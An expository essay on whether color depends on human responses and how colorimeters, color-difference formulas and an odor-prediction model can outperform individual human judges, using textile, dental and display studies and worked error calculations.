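# Instruments that judge color better than people, and whether language models could do the same for morality

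## What does it mean for a color to depend on human responses?

Color is philosophers' standard example of a property that depends on the people who perceive it. On one long-standing view, a tomato is red because it would look red to people with ordinary eyesight in ordinary daylight. Philosophers call a property response-dependent if a thing has it because it would produce a certain response in certain people under certain conditions. Some philosophers think moral wrongness is also response-dependent, so that an act is wrong because certain people would disapprove of it under certain conditions.

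If being red is a matter of looking red to people, it is puzzling how a machine, to which nothing looks any way at all, could be better than people at telling what is red. Yet it is natural to trust a colorimeter, a device that measures light and reports color in numbers that come from human color matches, over a tired person under a bad lamp. There is no such puzzle about a kitchen scale being more accurate than a person judging weight by hand, because being heavy does not consist in feeling heavy. If wrongness consists in what people would disapprove of, the same puzzle arises for a language model (an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to predict and produce language) that could tell right from wrong more reliably than people do.

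### Locke's two kinds of quality

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke introduced the terms "primary quality" and "secondary quality", though Galileo, Descartes and Boyle had drawn similar lines. The primary qualities usually include size, shape, motion and rest, and the secondary ones are color, smell, taste, sound, and warmth and cold. Locke described secondary qualities as "Powers to produce various Sensations in us by their primary Qualities". The handbook chapter *Primary and secondary qualities* gives the history behind this phrase. Locke and his contemporaries hoped to explain every change in matter by the size, shape and motion of its parts, so for them the primary qualities were the ones that explained such changes, and even magnetism could count as secondary. Philosophers today mostly use "primary" for qualities that are independent of perceivers and "secondary"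 for qualities that depend on them. In this sense, the way a surface reflects light is a primary quality, although no physicist would call it fundamental.

A power to produce a sensation belongs to the tomato, not to the person looking at it, so Locke's formula differs from the view that colors exist only in the mind, which Galileo held and many color scientists still hold. *Color realism and color science* (Byrne and Hilbert, 2003) quotes the vision scientist Stephen Palmer, for whom color is "a psychological property of our visual experiences". If Palmer is right, no tomato is red, and an instrument pointed at one has no color to measure. Locke wavered between using "color" for the physical structure, the power and the sensation, but the puzzle about instruments arises only if the word means the power.

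### The schema

Mark Johnston coined the term "response-dependent" in 1989. The general form of such accounts, which Antti Kauppinen sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence*, is roughly this:

*x has the property M if and only if subjects S would have response R to x in conditions C.*

The claim must hold necessarily or be knowable a priori, that is, by reflection alone. Almost anything can fill its slots, and most of the resulting theories are silly. Kauppinen gives the example of a theory that makes the wrongness of an act depend on whether J. Edgar Hoover would snicker at it just after waking up.

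For red, the usual filling is that x is red if and only if x would look red to normal observers in standard conditions. Crispin Wright describes these observers and conditions in unusual detail, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains his version at length. The surface must be in full view, fairly still and not too far away, in light like that found outdoors and out of shadow at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must know which object is in question, attend to it, have normal eyes and a clear head, understand the color word, and have no doubt that all of this holds. Wright's response R is the judgment that the thing is red, whereas other philosophers use the experience of its looking red. The people in the S slot are the reference group, whose responses set the standard. The response they would have in conditions C is the standard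 response, and it determines whether the thing is red, regardless of what any one person sees on a given occasion.

The word "red" now appears on both sides of the formula, which looks circular. Byrne and Hilbert reject the theory in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, but they defend it against this objection. The formula would be useless for explaining red to someone who had no idea what red is, but it can still be a true or false claim about which property redness is. The claim that squareness is the disposition to look square is circular in the same way, and most philosophers think it is false. They would hardly think so if the circularity made it trivial.

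In *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989), Boghossian and Velleman argue further that defining red as the disposition to look red leads to an infinite regress. A fire truck that looks red would have to look disposed to look red, and therefore look disposed to look disposed to look red, and so on, so nobody could ever see its color. Byrne and Hilbert reply that each longer description in this series refers to the same property, and that the viewer only has to see that property.

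### The trap of "whatever it takes"

The schema can also be made trivial in a more serious way. Nobody thinks that being circular depends on us, yet a shape is circular if and only if we would believe it to be circular, were we perfect trackers of circularity in perfect conditions. We can know this without inspecting a single shape, but it is true only because "perfect" here means whatever it takes to get the answer right. The same move works for weight, prime numbers and the number of coins in a jar. If the schema is to distinguish properties that depend on our responses from those that don't, we have to describe the subjects and the conditions without mentioning correct answers, which is why Wright includes details such as noon and the clouds.

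This suggests a test, which Yates (2008) lays out for squareness in *Response-Dependence*. The test is to replace the "whatever it takes" clause with substantial conditions and see whether one can still know the claim by reflection. The claim then becomes that a thing is square if and only if it would look square to statistically normal people who saw it well lit and in plain view. That may be true, but we could learn it only from experience. Wright thinks the corresponding claim about red can still be known by reflection, since anyone who understands the word already knows that red things look red to normal people in good light.

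Wright's explanation of the difference is that measurement is the standard for shape. A square has four equal sides and four right angles, and if a ruler and the eye disagree, the eye is wrong. The two mostly agree, but they might not have. The "if and only if" may hold for both shape and color, but which side explains the other differs. This question goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because the acts are pious, or the acts are pious because the gods love them. On Wright's account, our best judgments about shape track facts that were already there, while our best judgments about color determine the facts.

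Passing the test does not quite prove that our judgments determine the facts. We also know by reflection that a person who sincerely judges that she is in pain is in pain, but nobody thinks that her judgment creates the pain. She simply cannot be mistaken about it. Wright therefore also requires that there be no rival explanation of this kind, and he thinks there is none for color. If he is right, the colorimeter is an odd instrument. Everyone accepts that an instrument can overrule the eye about shape, but color has no standard beyond the responses of the reference group.

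### "Would look" and "does look"

The word "would" in the schema ties color to a disposition rather than to an occurrent response, which is one that actually happens. A disposition is a tendency to produce some result in suitable circumstances, and a thing can have one without ever showing it, as a glass is fragile even if it never breaks. A tomato in a closed refrigerator is therefore red although nobody is responding to it. A response can also occur without the matching disposition. Byrne and Hilbert give the examples of a white patch that looks green under a small green spotlight and a green car that looks a peculiar grey in an underground garage. The onlookers have normal eyes, but the viewing conditions are wrong.

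Philosophers have imagined that Medusa's face is yellow but kills anyone who looks at it. It never looks yellow to anybody, and wouldn't even if somebody tried to look. Most writers keep the theory that colors are dispositions and conclude that a disposition is more than the truth of a simple conditional such as "if someone looked, it would look yellow." A red chameleon on a green carpet in a dark room raises a similar problem. Meeting the standard conditions requires turning on the light, which turns the chameleon green, so the schema implies that it was never red. Wright moves the conditions to the front of the schema: if the conditions hold, then the thing is red if and only if the observer judges it red. The drawback is that the revised schema implies nothing about the chameleon in the dark.

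Boghossian and Velleman object that colors can't be dispositions because they don't look like dispositions. When someone switches on a lamp in a dark room, the colors seem to have been there all along, whereas a disposition would seem to come on with the lamp. This objection is weaker than it first appears, because the disposition was also there in the dark, and the lamp triggers only the response.

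People can be wrong about color even if color depends on people. The driver who trusts his eyes in the garage is wrong about his car's color. So in principle, something could make fewer errors about color than a given person does. How a device with no color experience could do this is a further question.

### Whose responses?

S could be actual people as they are, but then the color-blind and the inattentive help to set the standard, and it becomes hard to say what any of them is getting wrong. Most accounts of color instead use observers who are normal in the statistical sense. Wright avoids *ideal* observers of color because he thinks "ideal" could only mean whatever is good for judging color correctly, which would again make the account trivial. But an ideal need not be trivial if we can describe the improvements without mentioning a right answer, as "fully informed, impartial and calm"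 seems to do. The response people would have after such improvements is an idealized response, and it matters far more to moral theories than to theories of color.

The philosopher C. L. Hardin points out that people with normal color vision differ among themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997) reports that a sample some of them see as pure blue looks slightly reddish to others and slightly greenish to others again, and there seems to be no principled reason to call one group right. Jonathan Cohen concludes that nothing is simply blue, only blue for a certain perceiver in certain circumstances. Even if Cohen goes too far, the choice of reference group partly determines what color a fine shade counts as, though it hardly matters for tomatoes, which look red to nearly everyone. Colorimeters have such a choice built in, in the form of the standard observer, a published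 table of average human color-matching data.

Suppose surgeons swap everyone's experiences of red and green overnight. Read literally, the schema implies that grass will be red tomorrow, though the grass has not changed. The usual remedy is to tie the standard to *actual* normal observers, meaning people as they are now, so that after the operation grass is still green and everyone sees it wrongly. Yates reports that many people want this remedy, but he does not feel the need for it with color and is less sure about moral values.

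### Colors as physical properties

Byrne and Hilbert reject this approach and argue that a color is a physical property of a surface. For them, this property must belong to the object, and the eye must be able to recover it from just three kinds of receptor. It must also stay the same when the light changes, since a tomato does not seem to change color when it is carried from a sunny garden to a kitchen with incandescent bulbs. The best candidate is surface spectral reflectance, the proportion of incoming light that a surface tends to reflect at each wavelength.

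Metamers pose a problem for the view that colors are reflectances. They are physically different surfaces or lights that match in color for a given observer, and they exist because very different mixtures of light can have the same effect on the eye's three types of color receptor. Purple therefore cannot be a single reflectance. Byrne and Hilbert reply that it is a *type* of reflectance, a large set of different reflectances. They admit that such sets would not interest a physicist who did not care about human vision, but they argue that the sets are real and that rubies would have belonged to the red one even if humans had never evolved.

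They argue that response-dependence lacks a motive. Green things tend to look green, but square things also tend to look square, and nobody infers that squareness is a tendency to look square. They see no reason to include perceivers in an account of color but not in an account of shape. Seeing red requires eyes and a brain, but this doesn't show that red itself depends on them. Similarly, a thermostat can't detect that a room is below 65°F unless someone has set its dial, yet temperature does not depend on dials.

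Wright argues that color differs from shape because a ruler can correct the eye about shape, but nothing can correct it about color. Byrne and Hilbert deny that just thinking about color can establish a necessary link between being blue and looking blue. They concede that there might turn out to be such a link for some type of observer in some set of conditions, but they would count that as a discovery. The dispute is therefore over whether understanding the word "red" is enough to know that being red and looking red are linked in this way. Physicalists also have to explain what unifies a color, because squareness can be defined without mentioning people, but the reflectances that make up red have nothing obvious in common apart from their effect on human eyes. Byrne and Hilbert can reply that we mention human eyes only to pick out the set of reflectances, and that belonging to the set is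 a plain physical fact.

If color does not depend on human responses, an instrument's success needs no special explanation. The eye and the machine both detect a property that neither creates, and the machine may detect it more consistently, as a thermometer measures the temperature of bathwater more consistently than a hand does. People would still have to consult human vision to find the boundary of red, but their responses would not create that boundary. Those who accept response-dependence hold that the responses of a reference group settle what is red, so they must explain how a device that has no such responses could come closer to the standard than a member of the group.

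## How does a colorimeter work, and does it judge better than people?

A colorimeter relies on color matches that people made in laboratories about a century ago, so it doesn't need to experience color. Whether its readings are better than a person's judgment depends on what counts as the right answer, which some researchers have simply taken to be an instrument's reading.

### Matching colors with three lights

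In the late 1920s the British physicists W. D. Wright and John Guild independently collected the color-matching data behind the standard observer, the table that colorimeters use in place of a person. In this kind of experiment, an observer looks at a small disc of light with two halves. One half shows a test light of a single wavelength, and the other shows a mixture of three fixed lights, one red, one green and one blue, called primaries. The observer adjusts the amounts of the primaries until the halves look the same, and the experimenter records those amounts. Repeating this across the spectrum gives three curves, which show how much of each primary it takes to match each wavelength.

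For some wavelengths, no mixture of the primaries matches the test light. A pure blue-green looks more vivid than anything the primaries can produce, so the observer has to dull it by adding some red to the test half. The experimenter records that red as a negative amount.

Wright had ten observers and Guild had seven, and they used different primaries and instruments, but their results were remarkably close, according to *Tristimulus Color Measurements in Fading Studies*. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination, or CIE after its French name, averaged the two sets of results. Ragoo, Farup and Wold (2024) explain in *Apparatus and method for measuring individual color-matching functions* that the CIE also drew on an earlier standard for how bright each wavelength looks. The CIE then converted the curves into three new ones, X, Y and Z, with no negative values. The table of these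 curves is the CIE 1931 standard observer. Broadbent reworks the calculation from Wright's and Guild's data in *Calculation from the original experimental data of the CIE 1931 RGB standard*, and notes that the literature describes some of the steps only briefly. The CIE has since published newer tables, including the receptor-based one that Brainard and Stockman mention in *Colorimetry*, but the 1931 table is probably still the most widely used.

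So seventeen people represent everyone with normal color vision, and they reported only that two patches looked the same. We can use X, Y and Z to tell whether two things match for an average observer, but not whether either looks red. To sort samples into red and not red, we also need to know which values of X, Y and Z people call red.

### From a spectrum to three numbers

Nobody could test every mixture of wavelengths on human observers, but color matches are additive. If one light matches one mixture of primaries and a second light matches another mixture, the two lights combined match the two mixtures combined. This is one of Grassmann's laws, and it holds to a good approximation for small patches of light. Since any light is a sum of single wavelengths, the matches for single wavelengths are enough to predict the match for any light.

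To get X, one multiplies the amount of light at each wavelength by the height of the X curve there, and adds up the products. Y and Z work the same way with their own curves. Here is a toy version with only four wavelength bands, running from the blue end of the spectrum to the red end:

| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X curve | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Y curve | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
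| Z curve | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Light A | 6 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| Light B | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

For light A:

- X = 6×0 + 2×0 + 8×1 + 3×2 = 14
- Y = 6×0 + 2×1 + 8×2 + 3×1 = 21
- Z = 6×2 + 2×1 + 8×0 + 3×0 = 14

For light B:

- X = 3×0 + 8×0 + 4×1 + 5×2 = 14
- Y = 3×0 + 8×1 + 4×2 + 5×1 = 21
- Z = 3×2 + 8×1 + 4×0 + 5×0 = 14

The lights differ in every band, but both give 14, 21, 14, so they are metamers for this observer, who can't tell them apart. A light of (0, 14, 0, 7) also gives 14, 21, 14, although it has no energy in two of the bands. Reducing four measurements to three numbers necessarily loses some differences between lights.

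Suppose a person's Z curve is (1, 1, 0, 0) and their other curves are the same as before. They get a Z of 8 for light A and 11 for light B, and so see a difference where the table predicts a match. Real people also differ in how their eyes respond to light. Ragoo and colleagues cite evidence that the optical density of the eye's lens grows by 38 percent between the ages of 20 and 60, which reduces the short-wavelength light reaching the back of the eye. Genetic variants of the long-wavelength receptor also differ in the wavelength to which they respond most. Two lights that match for the standard observer can therefore look different to someone with normal color vision. That person isn't tired or careless, so it would be odd to say the colorimeter corrects a mistake in how the lights look to them.

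A spectrophotometer does the same arithmetic with many more bands. It shines its own lamp on a surface, measures the reflectance at each wavelength, and multiplies this by the published spectrum of a standard light, such as daylight, before applying the three curves. The green car that looked grey in an underground garage would therefore get the same numbers there as outdoors. Simpler devices have three filtered sensors that imitate the curves. Both kinds are colorimeters in the broad sense, and both need calibration, in which the user adjusts the device until its readings match an accepted standard, such as the known values of a white tile.

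### How different do two colors look?

Equal numbers mean a match, but two batches of cloth practically never have equal numbers, so a dyer has to decide whether the new batch is close enough to the customer's sample. The gap in X, Y and Z is a poor guide to this. In a 1942 study by David MacAdam, one observer made about 10,000 matches around 25 colors. *Development of colour-difference formulae* (Luo, 2002) plots the results on the CIE's color diagram. The just-matching colors around each point form an ellipse, and the ellipses in the green region can be at least ten times the size of those in the blue. If equal distances on the diagram looked equally different, they would all be circles of the same size.

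Color-difference formulas try to fix this by converting the measurements into a single number, ΔE, that is proportional to the visible difference. Luo counts more than 40 of them since 1936. The best known is CIELAB, which the CIE recommended in 1976. It calculates a lightness L\*, a red–green value a\* and a yellow–blue value b\*:

- L\* = 116 (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − 16
- a\* = 500 [(X/Xₙ)^(1/3) − (Y/Yₙ)^(1/3)]
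- b\* = 200 [(Y/Yₙ)^(1/3) − (Z/Zₙ)^(1/3)]

Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ are the values for a reference white, and very dark colors need a slightly different rule. The color difference is the ordinary straight-line distance:

ΔE = √(ΔL\*² + Δa\*² + Δb\*²)

If two samples differ by 1 in L\*, 2 in a\* and 2 in b\*, then ΔE is √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3.

CIELAB is a large improvement on raw X, Y and Z, but a ΔE of 1 is still easier to see in some colors than in others. Later formulas therefore split the difference into lightness, chroma (roughly, vividness) and hue, and divide each part by a weight that depends on the color:

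ΔE = √[(ΔL\*/W_L)² + (ΔC\*/W_C)² + (ΔH\*/W_H)²]

The CMC formula of 1984, for instance, divides a chroma difference by a weight that rises from 0.638 for a neutral grey to 3.4 for a color with a chroma of 100. A chroma difference of 2 in CIELAB then counts as about 3.1 in the grey but only about 0.6 in the vivid color, because people notice a faint tint in a grey much more readily than a small change in a strong red. Researchers chose these weights to fit what people said about pairs of samples, rather than deriving them from the physics of light.

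### Counting wrong decisions in the textile trade

W. D. Wright (2019) recalls the first meeting of Britain's Colour Group in February 1941, where H. W. Ellis is on record as saying that in his experience the trained eye was better than any instrument at detecting small color differences. Wright imagined that many people would still agree.

Keith McLaren devised a way to test such claims. Each member of a panel of colorists, the people who check dyed goods by eye, decides whether to accept each pair of samples as a match, and the majority's decision is treated as correct. An instrument with a color-difference formula passes every pair whose ΔE is below some tolerance. If the tolerance is 1, the formula makes a wrong decision when it rejects a pair with a ΔE of 1.3 that six of eight colorists accept, or passes a pair with a ΔE of 0.8 that only two of the eight accept. An individual colorist's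 votes against the majority can be counted as wrong decisions too.

The comparison isn't perfectly fair to either side. Luo explains that researchers set the instrument's tolerance after the panel has judged, at whatever value gives the fewest wrong decisions, and colorists can't adjust their strictness that way. But a colorist on the panel helps decide what the right answers are. The majority verdict is also an imperfect estimate of how different two colors look, since commercial acceptance depends partly on production costs and customers' opinions.

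Trained colorists often make wrong pass/fail decisions. Westland and Pan (2017), in *Advances in Instrumental Colour Pass/Fail Analysis*, describe a 1953 experiment in which eight colorists judged 287 color pairs. A later analysis showed that they rejected 24.5 percent of the pairs that should have passed and passed 13.3 percent of the pairs that should have failed. Several more studies followed, and Westland and Pan put the rate of wrong decisions among professionals at up to 25 percent.

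Instruments still fell short of this standard in 1970, although it looks easy to meet. *Colour Passing – Visual or Instrumental?* (McLaren, 1970) tested seven formulas against three sets of visual judgments. The Adams–Nickerson formula, a forerunner of CIELAB, was consistently the best, but a firm that switched to it from visual judgment would have made more wrong decisions. All of the increase would have been in wrong rejections, so the dyer would have had to redo more good cloth, while the customer would have received no more bad cloth than before.

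Jaeckel got a more favorable result in 1973 with a much larger dataset of 854 textile patterns and over 37,000 pass–fail decisions. He put measurements from a filter colorimeter into twenty formulas. The best formulas did significantly better than assessors who were too severe or too lenient, and no worse than assessors of the correct severity. Part of an instrument's advantage is therefore its steady threshold. A colorist may see differences perfectly well and still make many wrong decisions because he is stricter than his colleagues.

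Roderick McDonald, of the thread manufacturer J & P Coats, had eight professional colorists judge over 600 pairs of polyester thread around 55 standard colors, and a single observer judged about 8,000 more pairs around 600 colors. He fitted a new formula, JPC79, to these judgments. Steder (2012), in *A formula for evaluating colour differences for thread sewn into fabric samples*, reports that in a commercial trial JPC79 led to fewer wrong decisions than the best color matcher in a group at Coats.

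The result is striking, but it comes from a single firm, which seems to have developed the formula itself and tested it on the kind of product it was fitted to. The formula has some outside support. Clarke and colleagues, who turned JPC79 into the CMC formula in 1984, describe JPC79 as already in successful industrial use, and CMC later became the international standard for textiles. By contrast, Westland and Pan cite the view that plain CIELAB passes and fails samples no better than a single observer would be expected to.

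Most of this progress came from a better account of how people respond to small color differences, not from better sensors. Jaeckel used the same measurements for all twenty formulas, and some still did significantly better than others. CIELAB and its successors also start from the same X, Y and Z. *Factors Affecting Instrumental Measurement and Visual Assessment of Colour Differences* likewise concludes that modern instruments are more than good enough for most samples if people use them carefully, and that the main source of error is the equations.

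Luo's comparison shows how much the formulas had improved by 2002. It uses four collections of human judgments, named after the laboratories or researchers that produced them, and a combined error score in which 30 means roughly a 30 percent error in predicting the visible difference. The CIE now recommends the CIEDE2000 formula for small color differences.

| Formula | RIT–DuPont (156 pairs) | Witt (418 pairs) | Kim and Nobbs (307 pairs) | Bradford (2,776 pairs) |
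|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIELAB (1976) | 22 | 70 | 47 | 56 |
| CMC (1984) | 28 | 46 | 28 | 40 |
| CIEDE2000 (2001) | 19 | 38 | 23 | 37 |

Some of CIEDE2000's lead is unsurprising, because its developers fitted it to these same four collections. CMC is a fairer test because it is older than most of the data. It does better than CIELAB on three of the collections and worse on the fourth. Even the best scores leave plenty of room for improvement, because the experimental error in the human judgments is only about 10 percent with careful measurement and a panel of 20 or more.

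A formula also reflects the peculiarities of the people and samples used to develop it. CMC, which is based on judgments of sewing thread, treats differences in lightness as most visible among dark colors, but in later experiments they were most visible among medium ones. Luo calls the discrepancy a mystery, many times larger than chance could explain. Steder found that people see color differences differently when thread is sewn into fabric than when it is wound on a card, and that the formulas had to be adjusted to predict this.

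The best matcher at Coats was only one person, and an instrument that beats each colorist separately could still lose to three of them together. *Factors Affecting Instrumental Measurement and Visual Assessment of Colour Differences* recommends a panel of three observers as more reliable, and suggests that it may be preferable in some circumstances.

### Tooth shades and the problem of the right answer

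Dentists face a similar task when they choose the color of a crown. They usually hold a guide with a row of tooth-colored tabs next to the patient's tooth and pick the closest one. They can also place a spectrophotometer against the tooth to get a suggested tab. Many studies compare the two methods, but they often conflate repeatability with accuracy. Repeatability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree, and accuracy is how close they come to the right answer. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is repeatable but inaccurate.

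Instruments do well on repeatability. *Agreement and Consistency of Visual and Digital Tooth Shade Selection* (Soliman, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study in which three observers agreed on a shade in only 26.6 percent of cases, compared with 83.3 percent for spectrophotometer readings of the same teeth. It also reports that under varying room light, visual choices are about 75 percent repeatable and those of a digital mouth scanner about 87 percent. Readings still depend on who holds the device. In another study it cites, four trained examiners using the same model of calibrated spectrophotometer differed from one another by a color difference (ΔE) of 3.0 to 5.2, which is more than most people would accept in a crown.

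Accuracy is harder to establish, because it requires a correct answer to compare against. Baqleh and Alhouri (2026), in *Clinical Accuracy of an Intraoral Scanner for Tooth Shade Selection*, used a spectrophotometer as the reference. They compared its choices with those of a mouth scanner and three trained observers on 48 teeth in 16 patients. The scanner chose the same shade tab as the spectrophotometer 13 to 38 percent of the time, depending on the type of tooth and the shade guide, and the observers did so 0 to 44 percent of the time. On lightness alone, both were usually within one step of the reference, with no significant difference between them.

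These figures cannot show that the spectrophotometer is better than people, because the study treats its reading as the correct answer. If all three observers agreed on a tab and the spectrophotometer gave another, the study would record three human errors. Baqleh and Alhouri chose it as the reference because its repeatability is established, but the bathroom scale is repeatable too. The test they used to select observers came closer to having an independent answer. They covered the labels on one shade guide and asked ten residents to match five of its tabs to an identical guide. The best three each matched four correctly.

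*Assessing the shade matching accuracy among dental students* (Ahmed, 2024) has the same problem. Seventy students chose shades for two teeth under ordinary clinic light and under a corrected lamp, and the study again compared their choices with a spectrophotometer's readings. One of the two significant differences between year groups was in the spectrophotometer's readings of a molar. The investigator took those readings himself, so the difference probably comes from the patients' teeth and is little evidence of how well the students see color. Ahmed also cites a study in which the digital method found the correct shade in 66 percent of cases and the visual method in 39.4 percent, but those figures mean little unless we know who or what decided which shade was correct.

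In a more careful study, Soliman and colleagues had five experienced dentists and five senior students each choose shades for three regions of a front tooth in 40 people. An operator then measured the same teeth with a spectrophotometer. The two groups' average choices differed by a ΔE (a measure of color difference) of about 2 to 2.5. Half of observers can see a difference of 1.2, and half still find 2.7 acceptable, so this gap was visible but tolerable. Both groups differed from the spectrophotometer by about 12 to 16, and its readings were darker and redder than the shades people chose.

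Soliman and colleagues describe the result as disagreement between methods. They don't conclude that people are hopeless at judging teeth or that the device was badly off. To compare a dentist's choice with the device, they had to convert the chosen tab into L\*, a\* and b\* using published values, which other researchers had measured with a different instrument and a different arrangement of light and sensor. Some of the gap may therefore come from differences between the two instruments rather than from human error. Soliman and colleagues also didn't take repeated readings with their own device, so the study doesn't show how consistent it was.

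*Novel Trends in Dental Color Match Using Different Shade Selection Methods* (Hardan, Bourgi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 13 studies, but it doesn't settle the question either. Computerized methods overall produced smaller color differences than shade tabs, but the benefit came from digital photographs. Spectrophotometers showed no significant advantage on that measure (p = 0.57), although they led to fewer incorrect matches. The paper concludes that both photographs and spectrophotometers produce smaller color differences, but its subgroup analysis supports this only for photographs. Most of the clinical trials also had a high risk of bias.

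A better experiment would follow the textile trade's example. A laboratory could make one crown in the shade the dentist chose and another in the shade the instrument chose, and a panel that doesn't know which is which could say which one blends in better. That is roughly what patients want to know, and the test could show that the instrument does worse than the dentist.

### Predicting a panel's sense of smell

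Smell is a second case, with a much wider gap between the physical measurement and the human response. Nobody has a short set of curves that predicts a molecule's smell. In *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception* (*Science*, 2023), Lee and colleagues instead used a graph neural network, a machine-learning model that represents a molecule as atoms and the bonds between them. According to the Monell Center's *A Step Closer to Digitizing the Sense of Smell*, the researchers trained the model on about 5,000 known odorants, with descriptions of their smells from the fragrance industry. They then gave 400 new odorants to 15 panelists, whom they had trained to rate smells with 55 words, from "mint" to "musty". The model had to predict these ratings from each molecule's structure.

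The standard was the panel average, and the model's odor profiles came closer to it than the median panelist's did. The model therefore did better than at least eight of the 15 panelists, but some of the others may have beaten it, and Lee and colleagues claim only that it was as reliable as a human at describing odors. In one respect this is better evidence than the textile trials, because the model had learned from other people's descriptions of other molecules, whereas the color formulas were often tested on the same kind of samples, and sometimes the same judgments, that their developers had fitted them to.

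Single molecules are the easy case, though, since coffee and roses each give off a mixture of many. Mixtures of lights are fairly easy to handle because color matches add up, but smells often don't, because one component can mask or change another. *olBlend* (2026) identifies these non-additive effects as a gap in current methods, especially as there are few human descriptions of mixtures to learn from.

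Some recent results are encouraging. In *A General-Purpose Molecular Foundation Model Transfers Across Diverse Olfactory Tasks* (2026), researchers trained a model on the odors of single molecules and used what it had learned to predict whether people could tell two mixtures apart. It did better than competing models on three of four collections of human data. *Decoding Mixture Perception through Computational Modeling of Component Interactions* (2026) reports that its predictions of how similar two mixtures smell agree closely with human ratings. *Beyond Predictive Accuracy* (2026) cautions that a model may succeed on one collection of smell ratings and fail on another, because collections differ in their participants, rating scales and averaging methods. It also notes that a model can seem to understand mixtures when every component was in its training data, and proposes testing it on mixtures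 with molecules that were not.

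## How can an instrument outdo the people whose responses set its standard?

The smell model came closer to the panel average than most of the panelists did, although the panel average consisted of nothing but the panelists' own ratings. This is less odd than it sounds. The average height of a school class depends only on the heights of the pupils, yet a visitor's guess at the average can easily be closer to it than most pupils' own heights are. Similarly, what one person sees on one occasion is only evidence of the standard response. The argument for instruments then runs as follows:

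1. A thing's color depends on the standard response, which is the response the reference group would have to it in standard conditions.
2. One person's response on one occasion can differ from the standard response, even if that person belongs to the reference group.
3. An instrument can predict the standard response without having any color experience of its own.
4. The instrument's predictions can miss the standard response by less than a person's responses usually do.
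5. Therefore, an instrument can be more accurate about color than a member of the group whose responses determine color.

Predicting a response doesn't require having it, so a critic can't reject premise 3 just because a machine sees nothing. A deaf engineer can tell from a sound meter that a concert will hurt the audience's ears. But somebody must have had the responses at some point. For the colorimeter, these were the seventeen observers of the 1920s.

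Philosophers who deny that color depends on responses reject premise 1. Physicalists such as Byrne and Hilbert can still accept the conclusion. Palmer can't accept it, but he could agree that the instrument predicts what people will see.

Crispin Wright's version of response-dependence conflicts with premise 2. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his formula covers any single subject who meets his conditions, so anyone who meets them can't be wrong about a surface's color. An instrument could at best equal such a person, though it could still outdo everyone who is tired, distracted or standing under a bad lamp. But Wright's formula has a problem with fine shades. Two people can both meet his conditions and disagree about whether a light is pure green, and they can't both be right. It is safer to let the group set the standard, as premise 1 does.

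### How many people is an instrument worth?

Premise 4 is about the size of errors, and an invented example shows when it holds. Suppose people rate how yellow paint samples are on a long numerical scale, and the standard response to one sample is a rating of 100. A person's rating can miss this for two reasons. She may have a lasting bias, because her eyes make everything look a little yellower to her than to most people. She may also make a momentary error because of a poor lamp or a lapse of attention. Let the biases have a spread of 6 points across people and the momentary errors a spread of 8, where "spread" means the standard deviation, roughly the typical size of an error. The two kinds of error are unrelated, so they sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. We therefore combine them by adding their squares:

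√(6² + 8²) = √100 = 10

An instrument with an error of 4 does much better than this. If the errors follow a bell curve, it comes closer to the standard than a randomly chosen person about 76 percent of the time.

A group can match the instrument by averaging its members' judgments, because independent errors partly cancel. The average of *n* people has an error of 10/√*n*, which equals the instrument's 4 when *n* is 10²/4², or 6.25. The instrument is therefore about as accurate as the average of six people, and a panel of seven would beat it. Averaging one person's repeated judgments doesn't work nearly as well, because it removes her momentary errors but leaves her lasting bias.

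Suppose fatigue at the end of a long shift adds 5 points to every panel member's rating. The panel's error is then √(5² + 10²/*n*), which never falls below 5 however many tired people join.

| Judgments averaged | One rested person, asked repeatedly | Different rested people | Different tired people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 11.2 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 6 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 2 | 5.4 |
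| 100 | 6.1 | 1 | 5.1 |

An instrument inherits this bias if its makers calibrate it on tired observers. Its readings are then 5 points too high on top of its own error of 4, for a total error of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4. The bias is easy to miss because the instrument is still more accurate than any single tired person, and even than a typical rested one. Asking more tired people doesn't expose it, because they share the bias and so tend to agree with the instrument. Three rested people together would be more accurate than the instrument, with an error of about 5.8, but this helps only if someone thinks to ask them. The 5 points count as an error only because the standard conditions include being rested.

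The sizes of the errors also help show whether the instrument or people are probably wrong when they disagree. Suppose the instrument rates a sample at 100 and one rested person rates it at 112. Weighting each rating by one over its squared error gives a best estimate of about 101.7, so most of the gap is probably due to the person's error. If the 112 is instead the average of 25 rested people, whose error is only 2, the best estimate is 109.6, and most of the gap is probably due to the instrument's error. With a large enough panel in standard conditions, the average is the standard response, so any remaining gap is the instrument's error.

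### Screens that match on the meter but not to the eye

Something like this happened to the makers of video monitors. Studios had long used cathode-ray tube (CRT) monitors as their reference, and in 2011 Sony released an OLED monitor, in which organic light-emitting diodes produce the light, to take their place. A white paper by Sony (2013) reports that when technicians calibrated the two kinds of screen to the same x and y values, the OLED looked greenish next to the CRT. (Here x and y are the shares of X and Y in the total X + Y + Z. They describe a color apart from its brightness.)

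Lighting designers also know this problem. *The Limits of a 'Standard' Observer* (Baker, Esposito and Livingston, 2022) describes someone who tunes two LED fixtures until they match perfectly on an expensive meter, then shows them to people in the office, most of whom see two different colors.

Much of the fault lies in the 1931 standard observer. Ragoo and colleagues explain that the older brightness curve built into it is too low at short wavelengths, which causes errors especially among blues and violets. Like the tired panel's bias, this one is shared by every colorimeter that uses the table, so a second colorimeter won't reveal it. It probably did little harm while most screens emitted similar mixtures of light, because it affected them in much the same way. Sony's *OLEDとCRTのカラーマッチングについて* ("On color matching between OLED and CRT") attributes the mismatches partly to the table and partly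 to the growing variety of light that screens emit. It also mentions the large differences between people's eyes.

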